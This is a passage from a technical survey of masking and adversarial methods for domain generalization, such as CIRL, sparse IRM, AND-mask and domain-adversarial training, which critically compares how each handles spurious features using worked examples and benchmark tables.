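The first option has the lowest value of all ten, so training moves the masker towards it. The head and the nearly empty dimension become the inferior ones.

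Next, the network updates its weights, with a pull on each dimension proportional to 1 / (1 + e^s), the same factor that causes gradient starvation. The superior dimensions add up to 4.5, which gives a pull of 0.011, while the inferior ones add up to 0.7, which gives 0.332. In ordinary training, a single classifier would receive all five numbers, which total 5.2, and the pull on every dimension would be 0.0055. The mask makes the pull on the head about 60 times stronger because the neck and the grass no longer make the classifier confident.

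The network could lower the inferior loss by copying the neck into the nearly empty dimension, which the factorization loss is meant to discourage. A perfect copy would turn two entries of C from 0 to 1, adding 1 to L_fac and 5 to the total, but would lower the inferior loss by at most 0.403. Encoding more about the head is better if the head provides evidence that the other dimensions lack. Once the head dimension becomes a stronger predictor than the legs, the masker will select it instead, and the legs will receive the stronger pull.

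After training, CIRL drops the masker and the second classifier, and the first classifier receives the whole representation, including its information about grass. The mask therefore shapes the representation during training but doesn't filter anything out when the model is in use. The first classifier learns to use a dimension mainly from the passes in which the masker selects it, so a dimension that stays inferior throughout training may improve without helping the final prediction much.

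The factorization loss and the mask conflict somewhat, because uncorrelated dimensions cannot all be strong predictors of the label. For two equally common labels, the squared correlations between uncorrelated dimensions and the label add up to at most 1. With 512 dimensions, the average is at most 1/512, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.04. The limit is looser for the seven categories of PACS, but the conflict remains. The weight τ sets the trade-off.

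### Why grass can rank as superior

In the example, the masker ranked the grass above the head because its objective contains only the label loss. The masker plausibly detects which dimensions contribute less to the prediction, and Lv and colleagues argue that it does so precisely. But they also describe these dimensions as having less causal information, which is a different property. A dimension that detects grass predicts "giraffe" well in the training photos. If it also survives amplitude mixing, no part of CIRL pushes the model to remove it.

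The mask could even make the representation rely more on spurious features. The network has to find new evidence for the inferior dimensions to encode, and the factorization loss requires it to differ from what the superior dimensions already encode. The shape of the animal's head would meet this requirement, but so would the acacia trees behind it. If the dataset contains more spurious clues than causal ones, training with the mask may fill the representation with background features that ordinary training would have ignored.

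The adversarial mask pushes a representation towards something closer to statistical sufficiency than causal sufficiency. A statistically sufficient representation keeps everything that helps to predict the label. Lv and colleagues expect the causal information to increase until the representation explains all the statistical dependence between images and labels. As long as grass and giraffes appear together, the representation must include the grass to explain all of that dependence. Statistical and causal sufficiency coincide only if the first two modules have already removed every spurious feature.

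CIRL's losses don't use domain labels either, so Lin and colleagues' impossibility result for pooled data applies, and CIRL's only information about which features are spurious is the assumption about amplitudes. Pooling could still help on PACS, where the training images come from three domains. A cue that occurs only in photos lowers the loss on only some of those images, so it could fall in the masker's ranking, but a cue as strong as the colour in Colored MNIST would still rank first.

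Lv and colleagues motivate their method with the example of giraffes on grass, but they evaluate it on benchmarks where mostly the style, viewpoint or image quality changes. A dataset like Waterbirds, with a known spurious background, would directly test whether the method relies on the background.

### How much the mask adds

On PACS, Lv and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on ImageNet. They also left out modules to see how much each contributes:

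| Modules | Art | Cartoon | Photo | Sketch | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary training) | 77.63% | 76.77% | 95.85% | 69.50% | 79.94% |
| Intervention | 85.99% | 78.67% | 95.81% | 79.49% | 84.99% |
| Factorization | 80.52% | 78.75% | 94.37% | 78.57% | 83.05% |
| Intervention and factorization | 84.23% | 79.44% | 95.51% | 82.54% | 85.43% |
| Factorization and mask | 82.18% | 79.69% | 95.99% | 80.68% | 84.64% |
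| All three | 86.08% | 80.59% | 95.93% | 82.67% | 86.32% |

Amplitude mixing accounts for about five of the 6.4 points gained. The mask adds 0.9 points when combined with both amplitude mixing and factorization, and 1.6 when combined with factorization alone. Most of the 0.9 comes from art paintings, where adding factorization to amplitude mixing had lowered the score by 1.8 points and the mask restored them. On sketches, the domain least like a photo, the mask adds 0.13 points.

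The effect of κ is consistent with the mask influencing accuracy. Average accuracy was highest at κ = 60% and fell to 85.48% at κ = 90%, almost the same as without the mask. This drop is expected, since at 90% few dimensions are left to improve. Changing the number of dimensions from 128 to 2,048 made a difference of only 0.2 points.

These experiments don't show that an adversary is necessary. Randomly dropping 40% of the dimensions would also prevent the classifier from relying on only a few strong ones, and Lv and colleagues didn't include a random mask for comparison. They also didn't refit the last layer of the networks with and without the mask, which could have shown whether the mask adds information to the representation or only changes how the classifier uses it. The second is a serious possibility because the networks were pretrained on ImageNet, and such networks often already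 contain the useful features.

The closest competitor is FACT, the full method of Xu and colleagues. It uses the same amplitude mixing without causal factorization or a mask. Instead, FACT keeps a second copy of the network, called the teacher, whose weights are a slow-moving average of the first copy's weights. The network's prediction for an altered image has to match the teacher's prediction for the original, and the other way round. Lv and colleagues report these averages:

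| Benchmark | Ordinary training | FACT | CIRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| PACS, ResNet-18 | 79.94% | 85.69% | 86.32% |
| PACS, ResNet-50 | 84.08% | 89.62% | 90.12% |
| Digits-DG (digits in four styles) | 73.7% | 81.5% | 82.5% |
| Office-Home (everyday objects) | 64.72% | 66.56% | 67.12% |

CIRL's lead over FACT is between half a point and one point. On Digits-DG, it does better than FACT on two domains and worse on the other two. On mini-DomainNet, a collection of 140,000 images, CIRL reached 66.13% and the next best method reached 62.87%. FACT was not in that comparison, so amplitude mixing may account for the larger lead.

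The comparison on PACS also depends on how each team chose its final model. Xu and colleagues report that FACT with a ResNet-18 scored 84.51% when they chose the model by its accuracy on the training domains, as a real user would have to, and 85.69% when they chose it by its accuracy on the test domain. Lv and colleagues quote the higher figure. They set κ and τ on the training domains but do not specify how they chose CIRL's final model. If they used the training domains for this too, CIRL's lead is 1.8 points, which is larger than in the quoted comparison. If not, the lead is 0.6 points.

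Differences of this size are hard to interpret across papers. Xu and colleagues got 83.44% with amplitude mixing alone, while Lv and colleagues report 84.99% for what they describe as the same technique. This 1.5-point gap is larger than the mask's contribution. *Domain Generalisation via Domain Adaptation* (2023) reports that amplitude mixing and FACT improved little over ordinary training in its own tests.

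The benefit of mixing also doesn't seem to depend on borrowing another domain's style. Xu and colleagues did almost as well (83.40%) by multiplying each amplitude by random noise. In CIRL, mixing only images from the same domain gave 86.17%, compared with 86.32% for mixing at random.

### Do large classifier weights show causal information?

Lv and colleagues tried to measure causal sufficiency more directly with what they call representation importance. They took the classifier's weights on each dimension, rescaled them with the formula (x − min) / (max − min), and computed the mean and standard deviation over all dimensions:

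| Method | Mean importance | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 3.10 | 0.25 |
| FACT | 3.12 | 0.28 |
| CIRL | 3.22 | 0.09 |

The paper concludes that each dimension of CIRL's representation is important. It doesn't explain how the mean can be above 3 when the rescaling formula gives values between 0 and 1. Summing the rescaled weights for the seven categories would produce values that large.

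However it is calculated, a weight measures how strongly the classifier responds to a dimension, but not why that dimension predicts the label, so a grass detector with a large weight counts as important. The size of a weight also depends on the scale of its dimension. CIRL's lower standard deviation is more informative than the means, which differ by only 4%. It suggests that CIRL spreads its weights more evenly, as expected from a method that repeatedly hides the strongest dimensions from one of its classifiers. But a representation can use all its dimensions evenly and still lack information about the giraffe's head.

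Lv and colleagues also show heat maps of the image regions that influence the prediction. In one painting of a giraffe, CIRL responds to the long neck, while the ordinary network responds to a texture resembling a mane and gets the label wrong. This is the right kind of evidence because it connects the prediction to a part of the animal, but a few selected pictures can't show how often CIRL relies on such features.

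### Underused or spurious?

Later methods have kept the mask but interpret the inferior dimensions differently. *Dual-stream Feature Augmentation for Domain Generalization* (Wang, ALuSi and colleagues, 2024) first trains the network to remove domain information, then applies CIRL's mask to what remains. It describes the inferior dimensions as lacking causal information and spuriously correlated with the label, whereas CIRL treats them as underused dimensions that need to carry more information.

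Wang and colleagues use the inferior dimensions to build artificial training examples:

1. For a picture of a giraffe, find the wrong category that the network considers most likely, such as horse.
2. Take the inferior dimensions of a horse picture from the same domain, choosing one for which the network's prediction is especially certain.
3. Join them to the superior dimensions of the giraffe, and pass the result through a small layer that restores the original size.
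4. Train the network to give the giraffe picture a representation close to this combination and far from those of other categories.

The training teaches the network to ignore whatever the inferior dimensions contain. This is useful if they contain the background. But in the example with five dimensions, the inferior ones were the head and the nearly empty dimension, while the grass was superior. The procedure would therefore replace the giraffe's head with a horse's, keep the grass, and teach the network to ignore heads.

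Two parts of the method also seem to conflict. Like CIRL, it trains the network to minimize the inferior loss, which makes the inferior dimensions better at predicting the label. But it then constructs artificial examples as if those dimensions were irrelevant to the label. Wang and colleagues give the loss on these examples a weight of only 0.001, although they explain that the small weight balances a loss that remains large during training.

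Their full method scored 86.80% on PACS with a ResNet-18, about half a point more than CIRL, and 67.14% on Office-Home, where CIRL scored 67.12%. In their ablation, amplitude mixing and the mask gave 85.95% without CIRL's factorization loss. Lv and colleagues had not reported this combination. Removing domain information raised accuracy to 86.17%, and adding the examples with swapped inferior dimensions raised it to 86.51%. The remaining gain came from a second kind of artificial example, which swaps in the style of another domain. Since two opposite readings of the inferior dimensions lead to nearly the same accuracy, we cannot tell from accuracy on PACS which reading is right.

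Liu, Qin and He (2025), in *CausalCLIP*, turn the mask into a real filter. Their task is to detect AI-generated images, including images from generators that the detector has never encountered. They compute features with CLIP, a large pretrained network that they leave unchanged, and learn a mask M over the features E:

kept: M ⊙ E

removed: (1 − M) ⊙ E

One classifier is trained to predict "real" or "generated" from the kept features, and a second from the removed features. As in CIRL, the mask minimizes the first classifier's loss and maximizes the second's. But because CLIP doesn't change, the removed features cannot improve in response. The mask can only move predictive features between the kept and removed sets, and the final detector uses only the kept set. A penalty also favours keeping few features. This design cannot add causal information that CLIP lacks, but unlike CIRL's mask,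 it can remove spurious information.

Liu and colleagues trained the detector on images from one generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4, and tested it on 15 image sets from various sources. Average accuracy was 65.4% for a simple classifier on CLIP features, 79.4% with the learned mask but no adversary, and 90.5% with both (the paper's text gives 89.6% for the last figure). These gains are much larger than CIRL's on PACS, which suggests that filtering can help a lot when a frozen representation contains many features irrelevant to the task. The mask still ranks features by how well they predict the label in training, so if Stable Diffusion 1.4 left a trace that no other generator leaves, training would favor keeping it.

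Another option is to decide in advance which properties are stable. Tao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Humanoid-inspired Causal Representation Learning for Domain Generalization*, split an image into colour, texture and shape instead of using an adversarial mask. They treat shape as stable and the other two as dependent on the environment, but let the model reweight all three, because colour can distinguish a red apple from a green one. They base the assumption that shape is stable on knowledge of human vision, so it doesn't depend on how well each feature predicts the training labels. However, this assumption cannot separate an animal from its surroundings, since the acacia behind the giraffe also has a shape.

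## What do other learned masks remove, and how do they decide?

CIRL's mask switches off dimensions according to how well they predict the training labels, so it doesn't distinguish the giraffe's neck from the grass. Other methods mask weights, training updates or parts of the input. Some still choose what to mask by how useful it is in training, while others compare domains, look for suspiciously easy examples or rely on a person's judgement.

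### Searching a trained network for a better subnetwork

A network that relies on the background may still contain weights that detect the animal. Zhang, Ahuja and colleagues (2021), in *Can Subnetwork Structure be the Key to Out-of-Distribution Generalization?*, searched for such weights by freezing a trained network and learning a mask that switches each weight on or off. They found subnetworks that did not share the full network's reliance on spurious features. In the digit-recognition experiment, however, they learned the mask on data resembling the test domain, so the result shows that a good subnetwork exists but not that it can be found using the training data alone.

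Their practical algorithm, modular risk minimization (MRM), uses the training data:

1. Train the full network.
2. Freeze its weights and learn a mask that keeps the training loss low, with a penalty that favours switching weights off.
3. Return the remaining weights to their starting values and train them again.

The second step does not identify which weights are spurious. By itself, MRM keeps whatever predicts the training labels with few weights. It can also use the loss of another method, such as invariant risk minimization (IRM), in which case it detects spurious features the way that method does.

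*Sparse Invariant Risk Minimization* (Zhou, Lin and colleagues, 2022) traces another weakness of pruning after training to the size of the network. Suppose a linear model has 100 training examples, 10 causal features and 205 spurious or random ones. Because the spurious and random features outnumber the examples, the model can fit every label exactly without using any causal feature. The loss and the IRM penalty are then zero in every domain. If training ends at such a solution, the causal features have no weight, and pruning removes them permanently.

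Zhou and colleagues therefore limit the size of the subnetwork throughout training. Their method, sparse IRM, solves

minimize over weights and mask: Σ_e [loss in domain e + λ × IRM penalty in domain e]

subject to: at most K entries of the mask equal 1

To make the mask trainable, the program learns a probability for each entry and requires the probabilities to add up to at most K. In the linear example with K = 10, ten random features cannot fit 100 labels by chance, so the model needs features that predict the label. Zhou and colleagues present a proof that, in their linear model, training selects the causal features if K equals the number of causal features and the number of examples exceeds a bound that grows with the logarithm of the total number of features. In *Computationally Efficient Methods for Invariant Feature Selection with Sparsity*, Du and Banerjee (2025) describe their result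 as "the first correct non-asymptotic analysis" of this question, which implies that they consider the original proof flawed.

In the experiments, the spurious correlation was reversed in the test domain. Colored Object shows objects on coloured backgrounds, and CIFAR-MNIST pairs a photograph, which determines the label, with a digit that usually matches it:

| Method | Colored MNIST | Colored Object | CIFAR-MNIST |
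|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 22.6% | 51.6% | 39.5% |
| ERM with a size limit | 23.5% | 54.4% | 40.1% |
| IRM | 60.2% | 72.5% | 51.3% |
| IRM with MRM | 69.3% | 58.4% | 56.7% |
| Sparse IRM | 73.6% | 87.4% | 63.9% |
| ERM on data without the spurious feature | 74.5% | 87.9% | 83.7% |

The size limit adds at most three points to ERM, so the comparison between domains, rather than the limit, identifies the spurious feature. The limit keeps a large network from bypassing that comparison. On Colored Object, pruning after training made IRM 14 points worse, as Zhou and colleagues' account of lost causal features predicts.

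Zhou and colleagues also tested whether the colour was still in the representation. A small network trained to predict it from the Colored MNIST representations reached 89.2% accuracy for IRM, 83.4% for MRM and 50.0%, which is chance, for sparse IRM. Sparse IRM therefore removed the colour, whereas refitting the last layer leaves the background in the representation. This doesn't establish that the remaining features are causally sufficient. On CIFAR-MNIST, sparse IRM scored 20 points below a network trained without the spurious digit. It may have kept some information about the digit or learned too little about the photograph, and the test was not repeated on that dataset.

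### Suspecting the easy examples

Sparse IRM needs domain labels. Spurious-feature-targeted pruning (SFP) tries to do without them by treating a low loss as a sign of spurious features. Wang, Guo and colleagues (2022) argue in *Exploring Optimal Substructure for Out-of-distribution Generalization via Feature-targeted Model Pruning* that examples with a smaller loss contain more of these features, because a network fits the majority of examples, whose background matches the label, faster than the exceptions. They developed the method further in *SFP* (2023).

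Let p be the share of majority examples and s the overlap between their features and those of the exceptions, where 1 means complete overlap. Under the paper's linear approximation, the average loss exceeds the majority's loss by

(1 − p)(2p − 1)(1 − s)

If p = 0.9 and s = 0.2, the difference is 0.1 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.064. With an average loss of 0.5, SFP would flag every example whose loss is below 0.436. It penalizes the network's activations on those examples, which weakens the channels (feature detectors) that respond to them. It adds no such penalty for the exceptions, so channels that help with both kinds of example should remain.

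The assumption can fail when the causal feature also affects how easy an example is. In the earlier example with two cues, the causal cue was right 75% of the time and the background cue 90%. The best predictor for the training data has these losses:

| Causal cue | Background cue | Share of examples | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 67.5% | 0.04 |
| Wrong | Right | 22.5% | 0.29 |
| Right | Wrong | 7.5% | 1.39 |
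| Wrong | Wrong | 2.5% | 3.33 |

The average loss is about 0.28, so a threshold just below it selects only examples in which both cues are right. The causal cue is right in only 75% of the whole dataset, so a low loss is evidence of a clear animal as well as a familiar background. The penalty would weaken the response to both.

Wang and colleagues tested SFP on datasets where the object should nearly settle the label. In two of them, the background matched the object in 80% of the pictures in one training domain and 60% in the other. In Scene-object, which uses photographs of real scenes as backgrounds, the shares were 90% and 70%. Backgrounds in the test domain were random:

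| Method | Full-colored-MNIST | Colored-object | Scene-object |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.2% | 59.2% | 27.4% |
| MRM | 81.0% | 60.7% | 26.7% |
| SFP | 84.3% | 61.0% | 28.4% |
| ERM on data with random backgrounds | 94.0% | 75.8% | 45.5% |

SFP gains 22 points on coloured digits but only one point with real scenes, and the paper gives no margins of error. Its best result, 93.4% on the digits, comes from combining SFP with REx, a method that penalizes differences in loss between domains. REx reached 87.8% without SFP.

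MRM's gain of 19 points on the digits seems to conflict with Zhou and colleagues' finding that limiting the size of an ERM network barely helps. On their version of Full Colored MNIST, the limit raised accuracy only from 28.1% to 30.1%. The two teams pruned at different stages and used different data. Zhou and colleagues added label noise and reversed the colours in the test, so colour competed strongly with shape as a predictor in training. In Wang and colleagues' data, the digit is the better predictor, so a small subnetwork is likely to keep it. Sparsity alone probably helps only when the causal feature is already the best predictor.

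### Keeping the updates that domains agree on

A mask can also act on the changes that training makes to the weights. Parascandolo, Neitz and colleagues (2020), in *Learning explanations that are hard to vary*, give the example of two second-hand books of chess puzzles. One has hand-drawn arrows that give away the moves, and the other has handwritten solutions. A student could solve every puzzle by following the arrows in one book and reading the solutions in the other, without learning to play. Ordinary training allows a model to combine shortcuts like these because it averages the gradients from all the data, and a strong signal from one source survives the averaging.

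Their method, the AND-mask, computes the gradient separately in each domain. It changes a weight only if enough domains agree on the direction of the change. With d domains, it keeps the update to weight j when

|Σ_e sign(gradient of weight j in domain e)| ≥ τ × d

With ten domains and τ = 0.8, at least nine have to agree, since 9 − 1 = 8. An accepted update uses the ordinary average gradient. For example, with three domains and τ = 1:

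| Weight | Domain 1 | Domain 2 | Domain 3 | Average | AND-mask |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | −0.2 | −0.3 | −0.2 | −0.23 | Keeps the update |
| Grass | −0.9 | −0.8 | +0.3 | −0.47 | Blocks the update |

A negative gradient increases the weight, so ordinary training would increase the weight on grass twice as fast as the weight on shape. The AND-mask increases only the weight on shape.

Random patterns rarely pass the test, since the signs in ten domains would all agree only once in 512 times if they were independent coin flips. Parascandolo and colleagues prove that for purely random gradients, the squared size of the masked update shrinks exponentially with the number of domains, d, while that of the ordinary average shrinks only in proportion to 1/d. In experiments, the AND-mask prevented a network from memorizing random labels on CIFAR-10, which have no shared pattern to learn. When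 a network learned to play the video game CoinRun by imitation, the mask also improved its performance on new levels.

The AND-mask has a blind spot for correlations that vary in strength but keep their direction. In Colored MNIST, the colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other. Suppose the colour is the only feature and w is its weight, which equals the log-odds of the prediction. The gradient in each domain is the network's confidence minus the colour's accuracy:

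80% domain: 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) − 0.80

90% domain: 1 / (1 + e^(−w)) − 0.90

Both gradients are negative until w reaches ln 4, or 1.39. Beyond that point their signs differ, and the mask blocks any further increase, whereas ERM would continue to 1.73. The AND-mask therefore reduces the weight on the colour by only a fifth, leaving it above the shape's log-odds of 1.10. The test would work better if the colour predicted opposite labels in the training domains.

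*SAND-mask* (2021) also compares the sizes of the gradients. At w = 0, the gradients for the colour are −0.30 and −0.40, while those for the shape are −0.25 in both domains, so this mask would give the shape's update more weight. It also addresses "dead zones", where the AND-mask blocks so many updates that training stalls. SAND-mask reduces an update gradually as the gradient sizes diverge, so engineers can set a lower threshold for agreement on direction.

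The agreement principle can also apply to neurons. Ashok's method in *Learning Modular Structures That Generalize Out-of-Distribution (Student Abstract)* learns a mask over the network that favours features used in several training domains, but its evaluation on two datasets is preliminary.

### Muting the features the network uses most

*Self-Challenging Improves Cross-Domain Generalization* (2020) uses no domain labels and distrusts whatever the network currently relies on most. In each training step, the program:

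1. computes the representation of an image;
2. measures how strongly the output would respond to a small change in each part of the representation;
3. sets the parts with the strongest response to zero;
4. updates the network on its prediction from the remaining parts.

*Explainability-aided Domain Generalization for Image Classification* (2021) describes two ways to choose the parts, and the program switches between them at random. The first averages the responses over the whole image and mutes entire channels, such as one that detects brown patches. The second averages over the channels and mutes locations, such as the area around the animal's head.

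Like CIRL's mask, self-challenging forces the network to find more evidence for the label, but it calculates the mask from gradients instead of training a masker. It also has the same limitation, because if the network already relies on the neck, muting the neck may make it rely more on the grass.

In *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization and How to Fix It*, Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) included self-challenging in a comparison on 3D medical scans. The task was to outline organs, tumours and blood vessels in scans that differed from the training data, for instance in scanner type or disease severity. Results were measured by Dice score, the overlap between the predicted and correct outlines, with 100 for a perfect match. With the full training sets, self-challenging beat ERM on all six datasets, by 0.4 to 3.4 points. With only five training subjects, it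 beat ERM by less than a point on two of the four datasets tested and by nearly four points on a third. On the fourth, where models trained on CT scans had to outline abdominal organs in MRI scans, it scored 3.6 compared with 5.4 for ERM.

### Selecting part of the input

Masking the input has the advantage that a person can inspect what remains. Cai, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Combating Spurious Correlations in Graph Interpretability via Self-Reflection*, study masks on graphs, which consist of nodes joined by edges. One network gives each edge a score between 0 and 1, and a second predicts the label from the graph with its edges weighted by those scores. The usual aim is to find a small subgraph S with as much information about the label as possible:

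maximize I(S; Y), subject to a limit on the size of S

The mutual information I(S; Y) measures how much knowing S reduces uncertainty about Y. This objective does not require the information to be causal.

The Spurious-Motif benchmark tests this. Each of its graphs joins a motif (a cycle, a house or a crane) to a base (a tree, a ladder or a wheel). The motif alone determines the label, but in training each motif appears with its corresponding base with probability b. At b = 0.9, the base predicts the label 90% of the time. In the test data, the probability is one third, so the base doesn't help predict the label.

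To remedy this, Cai and colleagues pass the masked graph through the scoring network again and multiply the new scores by the old ones. Repeated passes can only lower a score, so an edge that scores 0.8 and then 0.5 ends up with 0.4. They measured the masks by the chance that a randomly chosen motif edge scores higher than a randomly chosen base edge. A mask can become a better explanation of the label without making the classifier more robust. At b = 0.9, with one common type of graph network, the mask measure rose from 72.0% to 80.5%, but classification accuracy stayed at 44%, compared with 33% for guessing. Further training on the repeated masks didn't raise accuracy there either, but with another type of network it raised accuracy from 45.8% to 58.0% at b = 0.7.

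Rationale extraction is the corresponding method for text. A selector reads the whole text and picks a few words, and a predictor classifies the text from those words alone. Selecting words this way can create a spurious correlation even when the data contain none.

Take 1,000 film reviews, half of them positive. Every review contains a comma and a full stop, as well as the word "great" if it is positive or "awful" if it is negative. The selector may keep only one word or punctuation mark. Early in training, it might happen to choose as follows:

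| | Selects the comma | Selects the full stop |
|---|---|---|
| Positive reviews | 350 | 150 |
| Negative reviews | 150 | 350 |

The predictor learns that a selected comma means "positive", which is right 70% of the time. The loss then falls further if the selector picks the comma in every positive review and the full stop in every negative one. It can do this because it sees "great" and "awful". The pair ends up with perfect accuracy and a rationale that consists of punctuation:

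P(positive | the review contains a comma) = 0.5

P(positive | the selector picks the comma) = 1

Balancing the reviews would not help, since punctuation and label are already independent in them. The correlation comes from the selection, which encodes the label for the predictor.

One countermeasure is to train an adversary to predict the label from the discarded words. The selector then learns to lower the predictor's loss and raise the adversary's, as CIRL's masker does with its two classifiers. While the selector picks punctuation, the discarded words include "great" or "awful", so the adversary can drive its loss to zero. If the selector keeps the opinion word instead, the adversary receives only punctuation and its loss cannot fall below ln 2, or about 0.69.

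Like CIRL's masker, the adversary doesn't help against spurious features that were in the data from the start. If most positive reviews mention a film festival, discarding "festival" helps the adversary predict the label, so training pushes the selector to keep the word.

Training can use domain labels to exclude such words. It compares two predictors that see the same selected words, only one of which also receives the domain label. If knowing the domain improves the prediction, the words relate to the label differently in different domains. In Colored MNIST, selecting the colour gives an average loss of 0.423 without the domain label and 0.413 with it, while selecting the shape gives 0.562 either way. The gap of 0.010 correctly shows that the colour is unstable, but it is so small that a penalty on it needs a weight of about 14 before the shape becomes the better choice.

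### Masking at random when one input is more stable

A random mask can be useful if another source supplies stable features. Diaz and colleagues' method, MaskGen, gives a network both the original scan and features computed from it by anatomix, a pretrained model whose output changes little between scanners and imaging techniques. MaskGen does not train anatomix further. While training the network, it switches off each input channel at random, usually with a probability between 25% and 75%.

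The masks are meant to prevent the network from relying on the scan alone. In a simplified analysis, where a mask removes either the whole scan, all the stable features or neither, the training loss is

π_both × loss(both) + π_scan × loss(scan only) + π_stable × loss(stable features only)

where each π is the probability of that case. A network that ignores the stable features does badly on the last term. Diaz and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, training cannot settle on such a network.

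They keep the scan because it may contain information about the label that the stable features lack. If it does, the best possible predictor in each domain uses both. But the best way to use the scan may differ between domains, and the trained network has only one set of weights, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that adding the scan helps in a new domain.

A network can use the stable features and still rely more on the unstable ones. In the example with two cues, the best weights are 1.10 for the causal cue and 2.20 for the background. Each weight is still the best when masking removes the other cue, so the same predictor minimizes all three terms, and it still scores 10% after the shift. Random masking can correct a network that has neglected a useful feature, but here the background predicts the label better in the training data.

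On the medical scans, MaskGen did better than this example might suggest. It had the best average rank of the ten methods, and some of the gains were large:

| Change between training and test | ERM | Self-challenging | GIN+IPA | MaskGen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abdominal organs, CT to MRI | 57.4 | 60.8 | 66.5 | 67.5 |
| Brain arteries, CT to MRI | 24.6 | 26.0 | 37.6 | 47.8 |
| Heart, milder to severe disease | 63.6 | 66.2 | 64.7 | 65.8 |
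| Abdominal MRI, different imaging phase | 25.3 | 28.2 | 50.3 | 46.0 |

GIN+IPA, MaskGen's strongest competitor overall, varies the appearance of the training images. It beat MaskGen when the imaging phase changed. With only five training subjects, MaskGen's lead on abdominal organs grew to 15.6 points.

Both the stable features and the masks contributed. On the abdominal MRI data, the validation score was 54.7 with the stable features alone, 51.8 with both inputs and no masking, and 60.6 with both inputs and 50% masking. Diaz and colleagues also tried random masking inside a network that received only the scan. It scored 33.0 on the brain arteries, compared with 47.8 for MaskGen. They present this as a comparison between two uses of masking, but the scan-only network also lacked the anatomix features, so the difference cannot come entirely from where the masks were applied.

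### Letting a person choose the concept

A person who understands the task can also decide which features a model should ignore, but the features need recognizable meanings. A single dimension inside a language model often has several meanings. A sparse autoencoder can help: it is a second network that rewrites the model's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large collection. A person can read the texts that activate a direction most strongly and may recognize it as, say, a detector of hospital names. That direction is a good candidate for removal in a model that predicts diagnoses from doctors' notes.

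If h is the vector of activations and v is the direction, scaled to length 1, the removal (called ablation) is

h′ = h − (h · v) v

Engineers can ablate a direction in a finished model or during fine-tuning, the further training that adapts a model to a task. Ablating the direction during fine-tuning makes it harder for the model to learn to use the unwanted concept.

This approach needs no domain labels and no examples that break the correlation, but it depends on the unwanted concept having a direction of its own. Suppose hospital names have the direction (1, 0) and a symptom has the direction (0.6, 0.8). A note that mentions only the symptom might produce the activations (3, 4), which have strength 5 along the symptom's direction. Ablating the hospital direction leaves (0, 4) and reduces that strength to 3.2, so the model loses 36% of the causal signal. Other directions may still encode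 the hospital, for example through the local spelling of drug names. Any spurious feature that nobody recognizes also stays in the model.

| Method | What it masks | Deciding signal | Outside knowledge needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRM | Weights | Usefulness for the training labels, with a penalty on size | None, unless combined with another method |
| Sparse IRM | Weights | Stability across domains, with a limit on size | Domain labels |
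| SFP | Channels | Strong response to low-loss examples | That spurious features make examples easy |
| AND-mask | Weight updates | Agreement on the direction of change | Domain labels |
| Self-challenging | Parts of the representation | Strength of the output's response | None |
| Edge masks and rationales | Edges or words | Information about the label in a small selection | A size limit; domain labels to detect unstable words |
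| MaskGen | Input channels | Chance | A pretrained model with stable features |
| Concept ablation | Directions in the activations | A person's judgement | Which concepts are irrelevant to the task |

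## Does adversarial training on domains or inputs reduce reliance on spurious features?

CIRL's adversary selects a mask, and the adversary in rationale extraction takes the discarded text as input. Two other procedures are also called adversarial training. In domain-adversarial training, the adversary predicts which domain a representation came from, and the network learns to make that prediction fail, which penalizes features whose distribution differs between domains. In adversarial training on inputs, the adversary makes small changes to the image that raise the loss, which penalizes features that such changes can alter. Both methods can penalize a causal feature that has both properties and miss a spurious feature that has neither.

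### Reversing the gradient

Ganin and Lempitsky (2014) developed the domain adversary for domain adaptation in *Unsupervised Domain Adaptation by Backpropagation*. In domain adaptation, a network trains on labelled images from a source domain and unlabelled images from the target domain, where it will later be used. Domain generalization provides no target images, but the same kind of adversary can compare several training domains.

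The network has a feature extractor, which computes the representation, and two classifiers that read it. One predicts the label and the other predicts the domain. The objective is

E = (label loss on source pictures) − λ × (domain loss on all pictures)

feature extractor and label classifier: minimize E

domain classifier: maximize E

The domain loss has a minus sign in E, so the domain classifier maximizes E by predicting the domain as well as it can. The feature extractor lowers E by keeping information about the label and removing information about the domain.

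Standard training software only minimizes. Ganin and Lempitsky therefore put a gradient reversal layer between the feature extractor and the domain classifier. It passes the representation forward unchanged and multiplies the gradient by −λ on the way back. With learning rate μ, a weight θ in the feature extractor changes as follows:

θ ← θ − μ × (label gradient − λ × domain gradient)

Suppose increasing θ would raise the label loss at a rate of 0.2 and the domain loss at a rate of 0.5. With λ = 1, the bracket equals −0.3, so the program increases θ. This makes label prediction slightly worse but the domain harder to identify. The value of λ starts at 0 because the domain classifier's signals are noisy at first, and it rises to 0.46 after a tenth of training and 0.99 by the halfway point.

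Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, justify the method with a theorem by Shai Ben-David and colleagues. Leaving out a term for limited data, it has the form

target error ≤ source error + distance between the domains' representations + lowest joint error

The last term is the smallest sum of source and target errors that any single classifier can achieve with this representation. The training lowers the first two terms but does not optimize the last.

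Ganin and Lempitsky reported these accuracies on target domains:

| Source → target | Source labels only | With the domain adversary | Trained on target labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST → MNIST-M | 57.5% | 81.5% | 98.9% |
| Synthetic numbers → SVHN (house numbers) | 86.7% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| SVHN → MNIST | 59.2% | 71.1% | 99.5% |
| Synthetic → real traffic signs | 74.0% | 88.7% | 99.9% |

MNIST-M consists of MNIST digits blended with patches of colour photographs. Only the backgrounds reveal the domain, so the adversary penalizes reliance on the background, which is the spurious feature. Domain-adversarial training failed when transferring from MNIST to SVHN, which is harder than the reverse.

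### How hiding the domain can remove the animal

Suppose giraffes make up 80% of the source pictures and 20% of the target pictures, and the rest are horses. A perfect shape detector outputs 1 for giraffes and 0 for horses. The domain classifier can guess "source" for every giraffe and "target" for every horse and be right 80% of the time. The shape therefore predicts the domain, although its relation to the label is the same in both domains.

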